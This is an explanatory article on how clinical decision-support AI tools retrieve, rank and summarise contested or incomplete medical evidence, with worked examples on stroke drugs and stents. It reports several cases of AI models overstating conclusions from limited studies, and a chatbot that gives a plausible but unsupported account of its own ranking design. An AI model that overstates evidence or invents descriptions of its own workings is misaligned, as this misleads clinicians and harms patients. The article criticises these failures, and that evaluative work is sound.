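# How AI Systems Present Contested or Incomplete Evidence in Clinical Decision Support

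## Kinds of uncertain evidence and the tools that answer clinical questions

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information while they decide how to care for a patient. For a long time it consisted mainly of electronic reference works and automatic warnings. In the past few years companies have added clinical AI tools, which are built on language models. The clinician types a question in ordinary words, and the tool searches the medical literature and writes an answer with references. The most widely used tool in the United States is OpenEvidence, which is free to verified clinicians and carries advertising. It received more than 42 million queries in September 2026, according to Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026).

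Many clinical questions have no settled answer. The evidence may be contested, meaning that studies or guidelines support different answers. Or it may be incomplete, meaning that it is absent, sparse, imprecise or too indirect to settle the question. A decision support tool still has to return a response, often to a clinician who has a minute or two to read it and has not seen the underlying studies.

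### How evidence falls short

Sometimes nobody has done a study that would answer the clinical question. Drug companies usually exclude pregnant women from the licensing trials for a new drug, so a doctor who asks whether the drug is safe in the first trimester may find only animal data.

More often, studies exist but include too few patients. Doctors treat vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, with steroids, and a lower dose might spare patients some of the drugs' harms. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) discusses a review that compared reduced with standard doses. The review's best estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients on the reduced dose. The 95% confidence interval, the range within which the true effect plausibly lies, ran from 60 fewer deaths to 36 more, so the lower dose could considerably reduce deaths or could increase them.

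Trials can also disagree. Doctors treat some strokes with a clot-dissolving drug, which for years was alteplase. Tenecteplase, a newer alternative, is given as a single injection instead of an hour-long infusion. Most trials found that patients did about equally well on either drug, but one, NOR-TEST 2, raised concern about bleeding in more severe strokes. That trial used 0.4 mg of tenecteplase per kilogram of body weight, while the large ACT trial used 0.25 mg, so the dose may explain much of the disagreement. A reader told only that "results were mixed" would miss this possible explanation.

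Guideline writers can read the same trials and still make different recommendations. In 2017 the American College of Physicians and the American Academy of Family Physicians advised treating most people aged 60 and over with high blood pressure to a systolic pressure (the upper number) below 150. Later that year the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association set the target for most adults below 130. The groups differed largely in how they weighed fewer strokes and heart attacks against the side effects of more drugs, so searching the literature further would not have resolved the disagreement.

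A practice can be standard for years before a good trial overturns it. In the 1980s doctors gave drugs such as flecainide to people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack, because extra beats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found more deaths on the drugs than on placebo. Databases still contain the older, favourable papers, and a search that ignores dates can return them.

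The last kind of shortfall is missing detail in the question. "Which antibiotic should I give for a urinary infection?" has no single answer until the clinician adds whether the patient is pregnant, how well their kidneys work and which drugs they are allergic to. Without these details, an answer based on excellent studies may still be wrong for the patient. *Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* (Lee, Davis and colleagues, 2026) advises clinicians to specify details such as whether the patient is an adult or a child. *OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026), a librarians' review of the product, found that the product's answers are often written for a practitioner in the United States unless the user specifies another country.

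### Systematic reviews and GRADE

When studies on a question are scattered, medicine's usual tool is the systematic review, which finds, appraises and combines all the research on that question by a stated method. Reviewers first define the question, commonly with the PICO template, which *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) spells out as population (for instance, adults with a stroke), intervention (tenecteplase), comparison (alteplase) and outcome (disability at three months). They then search for every study that fits, assess how well each was conducted and, where the studies are similar enough, pool the results in a meta-analysis. The handbook of Cochrane, a global non-profit organisation that produces such reviews, notes that results may be consistent even when all the studies are flawed, so reviewers must assess the quality of the studies even when their results agree.

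Reviewers then have to express how far a reader can rely on the pooled result. Most use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a framework with four levels of certainty. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to patients without assigning the treatment, starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if they find any of five problems, for which a 2026 review protocol, *Accuracy of epilepsy screening tools in community and primary care settings*, has plain definitions:

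- Risk of bias: errors in the design, conduct or analysis of the studies that distort their results.
- Inconsistency: results that vary from study to study in ways nobody can explain.
- Indirectness: patients, treatments, comparisons or outcomes that do not match those in the question.
- Imprecision: random error, typically from small samples, which produces wide confidence intervals.
- Publication bias: journals publish positive results more often and faster than null ones, so the published record makes a treatment look better than it is.

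For each level, the table gives the GRADE Working Group's definition and the wording that Guyatt and colleagues recommend for a treatment that appears to help. The definitions are paraphrased from the copy in *Navigation Support during Transitions in Care for Persons with Complex Care Needs*.

| Certainty | How the true effect relates to the estimate | Recommended wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | Lies close to it | Treatment has an important benefit |
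| Moderate | Is probably close, but could differ substantially | Treatment likely has an important benefit |
| Low | May differ substantially | Treatment may have an important benefit |
| Very low | Probably differs substantially | We are very uncertain about whether treatment has a benefit |

The verb therefore indicates how certain the evidence is. A summary that changes "may" to "does" raises the stated certainty by two levels without new evidence.

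A rating also depends on which claim the reviewers are rating. In the 2025 version of the method, certainty means confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold, or inside a chosen range. The threshold can be zero, when reviewers are asking whether the treatment has any effect, or the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would regard as important. Guyatt and colleagues work through a review of steroids for pneumonia that found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. The whole interval shows a benefit, so reviewers who ask only whether steroids save any lives do not mark the evidence down for imprecision. Reviewers who consider a benefit important only if it prevents at least 10 deaths per 1,000 do mark it down, because the interval includes benefits as small as 6. With a threshold of 5, they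 would not. Two competent teams can therefore rate the same data differently, and a rating is hard to interpret without the claim it applies to.

The interval in the vasculitis review includes both an important benefit and an important harm. Guyatt and colleagues would lower that rating by two levels, from high to low, before considering any other problem.

Certainty of evidence is separate from the strength of a recommendation. *Core GRADE 7* explains that guideline panels make a strong recommendation when the good consequences of a treatment clearly outweigh the bad, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. Suppose large, sound trials establish that a drug prevents ten strokes per 1,000 patients and causes eight serious bleeds. The certainty is high, but the recommendation would probably be conditional, because patients who fear a stroke more than a bleed will choose differently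 from patients who do not. A tool that treats "weak recommendation" as equivalent to "weak evidence" therefore misreports the guideline.

GRADE also does not measure a language model's confidence in its own answer. Model confidence can rightly be high when the certainty of the evidence is very low, for example when the model correctly states that the answer is not known.

People often mistake a lack of evidence of a difference for evidence of no difference. Suppose two trials each find the same number of deaths on a new drug as on an old one. In the large trial, the confidence interval runs from 4 fewer deaths per 1,000 to 4 more; in the small trial, it runs from 60 fewer to 60 more. If 10 deaths per 1,000 is the smallest difference that matters, the large trial is good evidence that any difference is too small to matter. The small trial can't rule out an important difference in either direction.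 Neither result is statistically significant, so a hurried summary might report both as "no difference". Cochrane's *Interpreting statistical significance* calls this confusion a common mistake and tells reviewers not to claim "no effect" when the interval still includes important benefits or harms.

Expert reviewers also have trouble interpreting non-significant results. *Beyond statistical significance* examined 2,337 Cochrane reviews and found only 139 cases in which the reviewers drew attention to a meaningful difference in a non-significant result. In about a quarter of those cases, they overstated the result, claiming a greater benefit or harm without mentioning the statistical uncertainty. An AI tool that repeats the wording of a published abstract will sometimes repeat a human error.

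### The tools

The rule-based alert is the oldest kind of clinical decision support in common use. People weigh the evidence and write a rule in advance, and the record system displays a warning when a patient's data match the rule, as when a doctor orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. Doctors cannot ask the alert questions, and its severity level is usually the only way it can show doubt.

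Edited reference works are a second family of tools. UpToDate, which has more than three million users worldwide, publishes topic pages with named authors, their disclosures and the date of the last revision. Its publisher now offers UpToDate Expert AI, a language model that answers questions from that material. Human editors decide how to describe a disagreement between trials before the model answers, which limits both what the model can get wrong and what it can cover.

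Literature-searching tools such as OpenEvidence, Elicit, Consensus and Scite search the studies themselves, and no editor reviews their answers before the clinician reads them. Scite displays supporting and contradicting citations separately. Martyniuk and McNeil report that by April 2026 OpenEvidence had licensing deals with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, Wiley and Cochrane. In July 2026 the company added letter grades for the quality of the papers it cites, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*.

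Finally, general-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini can answer medical questions from what they learned in training or after a web search. They are becoming harder to distinguish from the medical products. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) reports that OpenAI has released a version of ChatGPT for health, and that doctors often adopt OpenEvidence without going through their hospital's IT department.

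Whether specialised products answer clinical questions better than general-purpose models is in dispute. Researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared two medical products, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, with three general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores. On 500 exam-style questions, the general-purpose models got between 90.2% and 97.4% right, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate Expert AI 88.4%. On 500 items that measure agreement with expert clinicians, the general-purpose models scored between 77 and 88 out of 100 and the two medical products just over 60. Twelve clinicians, who did not know which system wrote each answer, also preferred the general-purpose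 models on 100 real questions from physicians.

OpenEvidence replied that the benchmarks could not be used to judge decision support tools and that the researchers had not given enough attention to data contamination, which occurs when a model has been trained on the test questions. That objection applies least to the 100 real questions. Still, an average score over many questions cannot show how a product handles a question on which the trials conflict.

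### From question to cited answer

Most tools that search before they write use some form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents and the model then writes its answer from them. The makers of OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI do not publish their architectures, so the description below covers the general method and may not match either product. It uses the stroke question as an example.

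A clinician might ask whether tenecteplase is as safe and effective as alteplase for an adult with an acute stroke. The software turns this question into a search, which it may rewrite or split into several. If the clinician leaves out a detail, such as the severity of the stroke, later stages will lack it unless the tool asks for it.

The tool then searches a collection of papers, guidelines or web pages and ranks passages, usually by how similar they are to the question. Even a good study cannot appear in the results if it is outside the collection.

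Next, the system selects which passages to give the model. A search may match hundreds, but the model receives only a small number from the top of the list. If these include the ACT trial but not NOR-TEST 2, they may not mention that a bleeding problem came up. The answer will then read as though the trials agreed, even though every sentence in it may be accurate.

The model then combines passages from studies that differ in design, size and date into a few paragraphs, and it can mix in material from its training. In the process, a "may" in the source can become a "does" in the answer. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* reports that specialists interviewed by NBC News warned that OpenEvidence sometimes overstates conclusions from limited studies. Their warning draws on experience and does not include an error rate.

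Last, the system attaches references. These let the clinician check the answer, which is an advantage over a model that cites nothing, but a genuine reference may still not support the sentence it follows. The references also give no information about the papers the search left out.

The references can also change when the same question is asked again. Martyniuk and McNeil asked DeepConsult, OpenEvidence's function for longer reports, about cervical screening guidelines for women aged 18 to 30, once in April 2026 and once in May. The April answer cited 13 references and the May answer 23, while UpToDate's article on the subject cited 74. About half of OpenEvidence's references dated from the past two years, against 22% of UpToDate's, and a larger share came from American sources than UpToDate's did. This was a single question, so it doesn't show how much the references usually vary, but a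 clinician who asked it in April would have worked from different evidence than one who asked in May.

### What a tool can do with an open question

When the sources don't settle a question, a tool can give a definite answer anyway, show the disagreement, answer a narrower question that the evidence does support, or decline to answer.

Ambiguity resolution means giving one definite answer. Lee and colleagues put the tenecteplase question to what they call ChatGPT 4.0, whose answer described the evidence as of 2024. In under ten seconds, it listed the main trials, mentioned the bleeding concern in NOR-TEST 2 and concluded that tenecteplase appeared to be a safe and effective alternative. That answer was defensible, because the American College of Emergency Physicians had done a full systematic review of the same question and its committee recommended using either drug, at the middle of its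 three levels of recommendation. An equally confident "yes" about low-dose steroids in vasculitis would be a mistake, because that evidence does not lean far enough in any direction.

Elicit took about ten minutes to answer the stroke question and said in its first sentence that most trials showed similar outcomes but one noted increased risks. ChatGPT drew on much the same research and reached a similar conclusion, but a clinician who read only the last line of its answer would not have learned that any trial had a different result. Lee and colleagues tried one question on two tools and caution that little research has assessed the accuracy of such answers.

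A narrower answer might be that tenecteplase restored blood flow better than alteplase in patients with a blocked large artery who were about to have the clot removed. EXTEND-IA TNK, one of the trials in the ChatGPT answer, studied only those patients. This answer is useful to a clinician whose patient is in that group, but it is misleading if the tool's output doesn't indicate that the question has been narrowed.

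A tool can decline to answer in two ways that can look the same on the screen. A scope refusal depends on limits that the company set in advance. For example, when Martyniuk and McNeil asked OpenEvidence for a poem about medicine, it displayed a message that the question was outside its scope. In an abstention, the tool declines because the evidence, the details of the case or the model's own reliability do not support an answer. A clinician who sees only "cannot answer" does not know whether the literature lacks an answer or the company has excluded the question.

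### Who uses these tools, and for what

The largest study of use, *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Information Platform* (Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, *JAMA*, 15 October 2026), analysed about 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period. The share of users who returned the following month rose from about 70% to 90%, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*

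Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied de-identified data but did not fund the work. Jeannot (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, adds that the JAMA Network itself licenses content to the platform. These ties matter less because the study counts queries and makes no claim about accuracy.

The researchers used a language model to classify clinicians' questions by purpose and topic. The sample contained 38.8 million questions, according to Arab 48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026). Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that 51.9% concerned clinical decisions. Among physicians' questions, 33.1% were about treatment and management and 13.9% about diagnosis. Trials conflict and guidelines diverge on treatment, so many of these questions probably involve the kinds of evidence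 described above, though the study did not count how many.

Physicians also asked many questions outside their own specialty, from 35% of questions among oncologists and haematologists to 88% among emergency physicians. The 88% may be inflated, because emergency physicians treat every kind of illness and a question about a heart attack may well have counted as cardiology, but the share was also high among surgeons (about 70%) and anaesthetists (73%). TechTarget adds that physicians asking within their specialty mostly wanted studies and guidelines, while those asking outside it wanted information about diseases and drugs. An oncologist who reads a one-sided summary of a cancer trial may remember the trial it leaves out, but a surgeon who asks about a blood pressure target is less likely to know that the guidelines differ.

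Recent graduates are heavy users. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports a use ratio, relative to share of the workforce, of 2.54 for physicians within ten years of graduation and 1.84 for residents and fellows.

The logs come from one platform, so they don't record how often the same clinicians use ChatGPT or UpToDate. Smaller studies provide some evidence. Bagla (2026) surveyed hospitalists, doctors who look after inpatients, and found that they used AI mainly as a supplement and preferred a platform made for medicine. In a randomised study of 101 physicians by a Stanford and Harvard network, those free to use any resource used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of their responses and all other outside AI chatbots combined in 19.8%. Those figures come from a press release by OpenEvidence (2026), and the study has not been peer reviewed.

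None of this work shows whether the answers were right. Jeannot observes that most published evaluations of medical AI concern diagnosis and licensing-exam questions, and that the reliability of these tools for choosing a treatment or dose is still largely unknown.

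## How retrieval decides which studies the model sees

When trials disagree, the few passages that a tool selects can determine the answer before the model starts writing. *DeepEra* (2026), a paper on scientific question answering, reports that current RAG systems select passages primarily by how closely they resemble the question, both in the first search and when re-ranking the results.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

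Older search engines match words. The standard formula, BM25, scores a document higher for containing a rare word from the question, such as "tenecteplase", than a common one, such as "patient". Newer systems often search by embeddings as well, or instead. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network called an encoder produces from a text. Training adjusts the encoder until texts on similar subjects get similar lists, so a search for "heart attack" can find a paper that uses only the term "myocardial infarction".

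The system computes an embedding for every document in advance and another for each question as it arrives. It then compares them, usually by cosine similarity. *Leveraging Language Models and RAG for Efficient Knowledge Discovery in Clinical Environments* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which **q** is the question's embedding and **d** is a document's:

$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d}) = \frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}\|}$$

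To compare a question with a paper, the system multiplies their embeddings, which are lists of numbers, entry by entry and adds up the results. It then divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so that only their direction affects the score. If embeddings had just two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a paper at (4, 3) would score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while a paper at (4, −3) would score 0. The system ranks the papers by this score.

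The similarity formula has no term for a study's quality, date or number of patients. Words such as "randomised" in a paper's text can shift its embedding a little, but only towards questions that use similar language. The embedding of a 2003 paper also can't reflect a 2007 trial that refuted it, because the text predates the trial.

Texts with opposite meanings can also score as nearly identical. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that this can happen with "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour". In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.9608 between an instruction to withhold a study drug from people with chest tightness and an instruction to administer it. He attributes this to wording, because reversing an instruction may change one word, while restating it faithfully can change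 nearly all of them.

Embeddings carry some information about negation. Frias tested whether encoders could tell reversals from paraphrases when both shared equally many words with the original. His two best encoders did so with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the encoders did worse, and his test sets had only ten pairs per condition.

This weakness helps somewhat in a first search, because an encoder that barely separates "stents prevent heart attacks" from "stents do not prevent heart attacks" will tend to find papers of both kinds. It can do harm afterwards, because developers often filter out near-duplicates so that the model doesn't receive five versions of one finding. Frias tested a widely available filter at its default cut-off of 0.95 and found that it removed the disagreeing text 20% to 90% of the time. He did not test a clinical product,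 but any tool with a similar filter could retrieve a dissenting trial and then discard it as a duplicate.

### An example: stents for stable angina

Stable angina is chest pain that comes on predictably with exertion, usually from a narrowed coronary artery. For years doctors routinely treated it with percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), in which they widened the artery and inserted a small mesh tube called a stent. Many expected this to prevent heart attacks and deaths.

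The COURAGE trial tested that expectation in 2,287 patients. All received drugs and lifestyle advice, and half also had PCI. *Optimal medical therapy with or without PCI for stable coronary disease* (2007) reports that 19.0% of the PCI group and 18.5% of the others had died or had a heart attack after 4.6 years. *Initial Invasive or Conservative Strategy for Stable Coronary Disease* (Maron, Hochman and colleagues, 2020) reports the larger ISCHEMIA trial, in which 5,179 patients started either with drugs alone or with drugs plus a stent or bypass surgery where feasible. There were 144 deaths in the first group and 145 in the second.

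Suppose a clinician had asked about stents soon after the first contrary results appeared. The following numbers are invented. The database holds 40 papers that are equally similar to the question: 34 older ones that favour stenting and 6 newer ones that do not. The tool passes five to the model. Since similarity cannot separate the papers, treat the choice as random. The chance that none of the six newer papers gets through is

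$$\frac{\binom{34}{5}}{\binom{40}{5}} = \frac{278{,}256}{658{,}008} \approx 42\%$$

There is another 42% chance that exactly one newer paper reaches the model, leaving four papers in favour and one against. The newer papers make up a majority of the five less than 2% of the time. Passing ten papers instead of five lowers the chance of missing all six newer ones to about 15%, and passing twenty lowers it to about 1%. But the older papers would still usually outnumber the newer ones, and a model that counts papers would still favour stents.

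Alex Knapp, a student at the University of Chicago, makes the same argument in Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic*. She expects AI reference tools to fail when new evidence exists but older studies still outnumber it. She infers this from how similarity ranking works and did not test a tool on the literature from such a period.

The disagreement was also more complicated than 34 against 6. NEJM Clinician's summary of COURAGE reports that 66% of the PCI group were free of angina at one year, against 58% on medical therapy alone, and that the advantage had disappeared by five years. Prasad and Cifu (2013), in *The reversal of cardiology practices*, reply that the patients knew whether they had had the procedure, so the relief may have been a placebo effect. *A Narrative Review of Revascularization in Chronic Coronary Syndrome/Disease* argues that restoring blood flow still improves the outlook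 for patients with significant ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The question "do stents help in stable angina?" matches papers about pain and papers about survival equally well, and a tool that retrieves only one kind will answer only part of it.

### How often trials overturn a practice

Vinay Prasad and Adam Cifu, two American physicians, use the term "medical reversal" for cases where a new trial, better designed or larger than its predecessors, contradicts current medical practice. Their first count of reversals, which The Incidental Economist's *How much of what doctors do is wrong?* quotes, covered the *New England Journal of Medicine* for 2009. Of 124 articles about a medical practice, 16 (13%) reported a reversal.

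In Retraction Watch's *So how often does medical consensus turn out to be wrong?* (2011), Prasad said the true rate could be higher or lower than the estimate. Leading journals compete for large trials that overturn a practice, which raises the estimate. But 72% of the articles tested new treatments, so most established treatments went unexamined.

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) extended the count to 2001–2010 and separated the two kinds of article. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40.2%) reversed it and 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed it. Prasad and Cifu's cardiology paper gives the share reversed as 46%, which does not match its own counts, and concludes that nearly half of medical practices may be in error. This conclusion goes too far because researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt.

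*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019), a third count, found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials, again 13%. Systematic reviews of the same practices confirmed 209 of the reversals and were inconclusive on 109, and the team found no review for the other 78. A trial that contradicts standard care therefore often starts a period of contested evidence.

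Researchers can keep publishing papers in defense of a treatment long after it has been refuted. Prasad cites work by John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of medical research, showing that a decade passed before papers defending one refuted treatment became uncommon. A recent date therefore does not guarantee that a paper reflects the better evidence.

### What contradictory abstracts do to an answer

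Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, tested how models answer when the retrieved papers conflict. They took consumer leaflets for 1,476 medicines, published by Australia's medicines regulator, and turned six standard headings from each into questions, such as whether the HIV drug abacavir has side effects. They used the leaflets' text as the correct answers to the resulting 8,856 questions.

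The team then searched PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, and retrieved about 400,000 records from 1975 to 2025. For each question, they kept up to 20 abstracts spread across publication years, choosing the most cited within each year. The search found at least one abstract for 1,074 of the medicines, and questions with any evidence had an average of about 14 abstracts.

Software scored how much the retrieved abstracts contradicted each other. For each pair of abstracts, it picked out pairs of sentences on similar subjects (cosine similarity of at least 0.75), and a classifier trained on medical text estimated the probability that one sentence contradicted the other. The highest probability became the pair of abstracts' score. An abstract's overall score was the average of its scores with all the other abstracts retrieved for the question.

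Five open-weight models answered from five abstracts at a time, under three conditions: the abstracts that ranked highest for similarity, those with the highest contradiction scores, and those with the lowest contradiction scores. The models were instructed to use only those abstracts and to reply "Insufficient evidence" if the abstracts didn't contain enough evidence to answer. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap between an answer and the leaflet on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is calculated from the first two columns of scores.

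| Model (year) | Most similar | Most contradictory | Least contradictory | Fall from most similar to most contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B (2024) | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.151 | 4% |
| Gemma 3 270M (2025) | 0.066 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 14% |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B (2024) | 0.156 | 0.134 | 0.137 | 14% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 0.163 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 20% |

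Knapp's article cites a study by Javadi and colleagues for the claim that contradictory documents reduce accuracy "by up to 20%". The 20% is Mixtral's fall in word overlap, from 0.163 to 0.131. The study did not measure how many answers became wrong. Javadi and colleagues put the average fall in word overlap at 18.2%, but their results for the five models average about 12%. They also report an average fall of 8.3% on a second measure, which compares meaning instead of words, but that is Mixtral's figure alone. The average over the five models is about 5%.

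Contradiction probably explains only part of this smaller loss. The models' average score was 0.131 with the most similar abstracts, 0.114 with the most contradictory and 0.118 with the least contradictory. About three quarters of the drop also occurred when the software chose abstracts for their agreement, probably because it ignored how well an abstract fitted the question when selecting for either high or low contradiction.

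The contradiction scores are doubtful. More than half of the abstracts scored above 0.6 out of 1, which is a lot of conflict for papers on ordinary drug questions. A single pair of sentences can produce a high score, and two sentences about different doses or patients may look contradictory when both are true. The team does not report checking the scores against human readers' judgments.

Knapp also writes that the model merges the contradiction into its answer instead of showing it to the user. That may well happen, but Javadi and colleagues compared the answers with leaflets and did not count how many mentioned a disagreement. All five models are also far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The experiment does show that changing the five abstracts changes the answer. The order of the abstracts can also change the answer, and a later section covers that separate effect.

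### Weighting by date, design and source

Cosine similarity ignores publication date, among other things, so an obvious fix is to add the date to the ranking. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a clinical system that raises the scores of recent papers by 15%. Its designers kept the boost small so that it would not override a highly relevant older paper. Still, a recent paper that scores 0.70 rises to 0.805 and overtakes an older one at 0.80. When many papers on a topic have similar scores, this boost can reorder most of the list.

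Javadi and colleagues' ranking gave dates even more influence. Their formula adds points for publication year, from 0 for the oldest abstract in the pool to 0.3 for the newest. They call this term temporal diversity, but it only rewards newer papers. A 0.2 difference in cosine similarity to the question changes the score by only about 0.1. Their "most similar" abstracts therefore also tended to be newer, which makes the conditions even harder to compare.

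Weighting recent papers more heavily can rank a weak new study above a strong old one. This weighting would have helped COURAGE shortly after it was published in 2007. By 2026, COURAGE is nineteen years old and ISCHEMIA is six, so the same weighting could rank a small new study with no control group above both.

Other systems weight studies by design. *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph* (2026) describes one, Med-R², which uses a rule set by hand to score each paper by its place in the evidence hierarchy, where randomised trials rank above observational studies. This would help a large trial rank above many weaker studies. But a badly run trial has the same label as a good one, whereas GRADE lowers its rating for faults the label does not show. Trials are also often too small or too short to detect rare harms, and they usually leave out pregnant women. A ranking that always puts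 trials first can therefore push down the only studies that bear on a safety question.

Software could try to judge the quality of evidence more finely by using models that predict it from features such as design and sample size. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025) reports that such models have reached 60–70% accuracy, so a tool that relied on them would misjudge roughly one paper in three.

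*META-RAG* (2025) uses methods from meta-analysis to re-rank papers by reliability, heterogeneity (how much results differ between studies) and applicability to the patient, and to exclude findings it rates as untrustworthy. The heterogeneity check should be used carefully when a practice is about to be overturned, because the first large trial to contradict the older studies will also differ most from them. If the software treats that difference as a fault, it will remove the trial the clinician most needs to see.

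Tools can also favour trusted sources, such as leading journals and guidelines. A boost for leading journals would have raised the ranking of COURAGE and ISCHEMIA, which both appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Favouring guidelines is riskier when new evidence reverses accepted practice. In several of the 16 reversals from 2009, the new trial contradicted guidelines in force at the time, so a tool that put guidelines first would have led with the outdated advice. Ranking by citations also favours older papers, which have had longer to collect them. Javadi and colleagues avoided this by comparing citation counts only among papers from the same year.

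### Searching for the opposing view

A system can also run a second search for studies that disagree. Ordinary query expansion adds synonyms, such as "mastalgia" for "breast pain", which finds more papers on the topic but does not target opposing findings. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) built a system that also searches for contradicting papers. They entered it in the 2025 biomedical task at TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. The task asked for up to three papers that support a given sentence and up to three that contradict it.

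The team developed the system on SciFact, a smaller collection in which people had already labelled papers as supporting or contradicting a claim. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first correct paper always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Their elaborate embedding-based methods scored 0.023 on contradictions, equivalent to the first correct paper always coming about 43rd. A system built on BM25 scored 0.750. Filtering the embedding results improved the search for contradictions but lost supporting papers, so the team used separate pipelines for support and contradiction. The system came second on contradictions in the official evaluation.

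The contradiction pipeline retrieves 1,000 papers by keyword and keeps only sentences that contain one of 23 common negation patterns, such as "no evidence of". A classifier then checks those sentences, and the system returns the first three the classifier labels as contradictions. This can miss contradictory findings that are stated without negation. For example, the trial of heart-rhythm drugs after a heart attack found that more patients died on the drug than on placebo, which contradicts a claim of benefit.

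The system also does not assess the quality of the three papers it returns. If many sound trials support a treatment, the system might still return three poor studies against it, and an answer that gave both sides equal space would make settled evidence look contested. A clinician can run a crude version of the same search by asking a follow-up question about recent studies that contradict the answer, as one reader of Knapp's article suggests.

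### Removing retracted and superseded papers

Journals retract papers for serious error or misconduct, so a tool should not rely on them. The model cannot be counted on to recognise these papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. GPT OSS 120B wrongly classed 82% of them as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 72B 88%. Only 28 of 34,070 sound articles judged from title and abstract were wrongly classed as retracted. A tool therefore needs to check papers against an up-to-date list of retractions before the model reads them.

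There is no list of superseded papers like the one for retracted papers. Journals do not retract an honest study because a later trial reached a different result, so the older papers in favour of stents remain in the databases unmarked. Someone has to decide whether a newer study has replaced them, and that decision is often uncertain. Herrera-Perez and colleagues first identified 415 reversals, then dropped 19 because systematic reviews refuted those reversals. A tool that had deleted the older literature on those 19 practices would have removed studies whose conclusions later reviews supported. Deleting a paper also hides the disagreement from the clinician, whereas keeping it with a note that later trials contradict it would leave the disagreement visible.

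### What vendors disclose about ranking

*VerifAI* (2026) describes an open-source biomedical search engine and how the engine combines keyword and embedding scores, so outside researchers can change one part and measure the effect.

Much less is public about the commercial products. OpenEvidence's licensing deals affect which papers the tool can search. Its letter grades may or may not affect the ranking, since a tool can select papers only by their similarity to the query and grade them afterwards.

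One of Knapp's readers pasted her article into OpenEvidence and asked it to comment on its own design. The chatbot replied that it uses several retrieval stages, gives weight to study design, source and date, and is built to show disagreements. This reply is not evidence of how the product works, because a language model can produce a plausible description of a system without access to its ranking code. The description also closely follows the list of remedies in Knapp's article.

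A tool's references are better evidence of how it selects studies. In the librarians' comparison on cervical screening, OpenEvidence's references were more recent than UpToDate's. Its ranking could favor recent papers, or its collection could contain more of them. To tell which, testers would need to ask about many topics where recent trials reversed earlier findings, confirm that the tool's collection contains both the old and the new trials, and record which ones it cites.

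## How models summarise weak or mixed studies

Even when a tool retrieves every relevant study, the model still has to condense them into a sentence or two that a clinician can use. It does this in seconds without a stated method, whereas systematic reviewers follow one that takes 67 weeks on average (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025, *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*).

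In the spring of 2023, Yun, Trikalinos and colleagues interviewed 16 experts for *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of Large Language Models for Medical Systematic Reviews* (2023) and showed them evidence summaries written by ChatGPT and two smaller models. All 16 thought at least some of the summaries looked like real reviews at first glance, but they objected that the models drew strong conclusions without evidence and did not assess the studies' risk of bias. The models generated the summaries from their training data, without being given the papers, which may explain some of these problems. Later tests provided the papers.

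### How a result turns into advice

In an invented trial of 180 men over 70 with heart failure, fewer of those who took a new drug went back into hospital within 90 days. A summary might read, "The drug reduces hospital admissions in heart failure and should be considered."

That sentence extends a result in older men to everyone with heart failure. It also changes the past tense to the present, so the result of one trial reads as a general fact, and it adds a recommendation that the trial alone cannot support. A clinician treating a woman of 50 could not tell from it that the trial included only older men.

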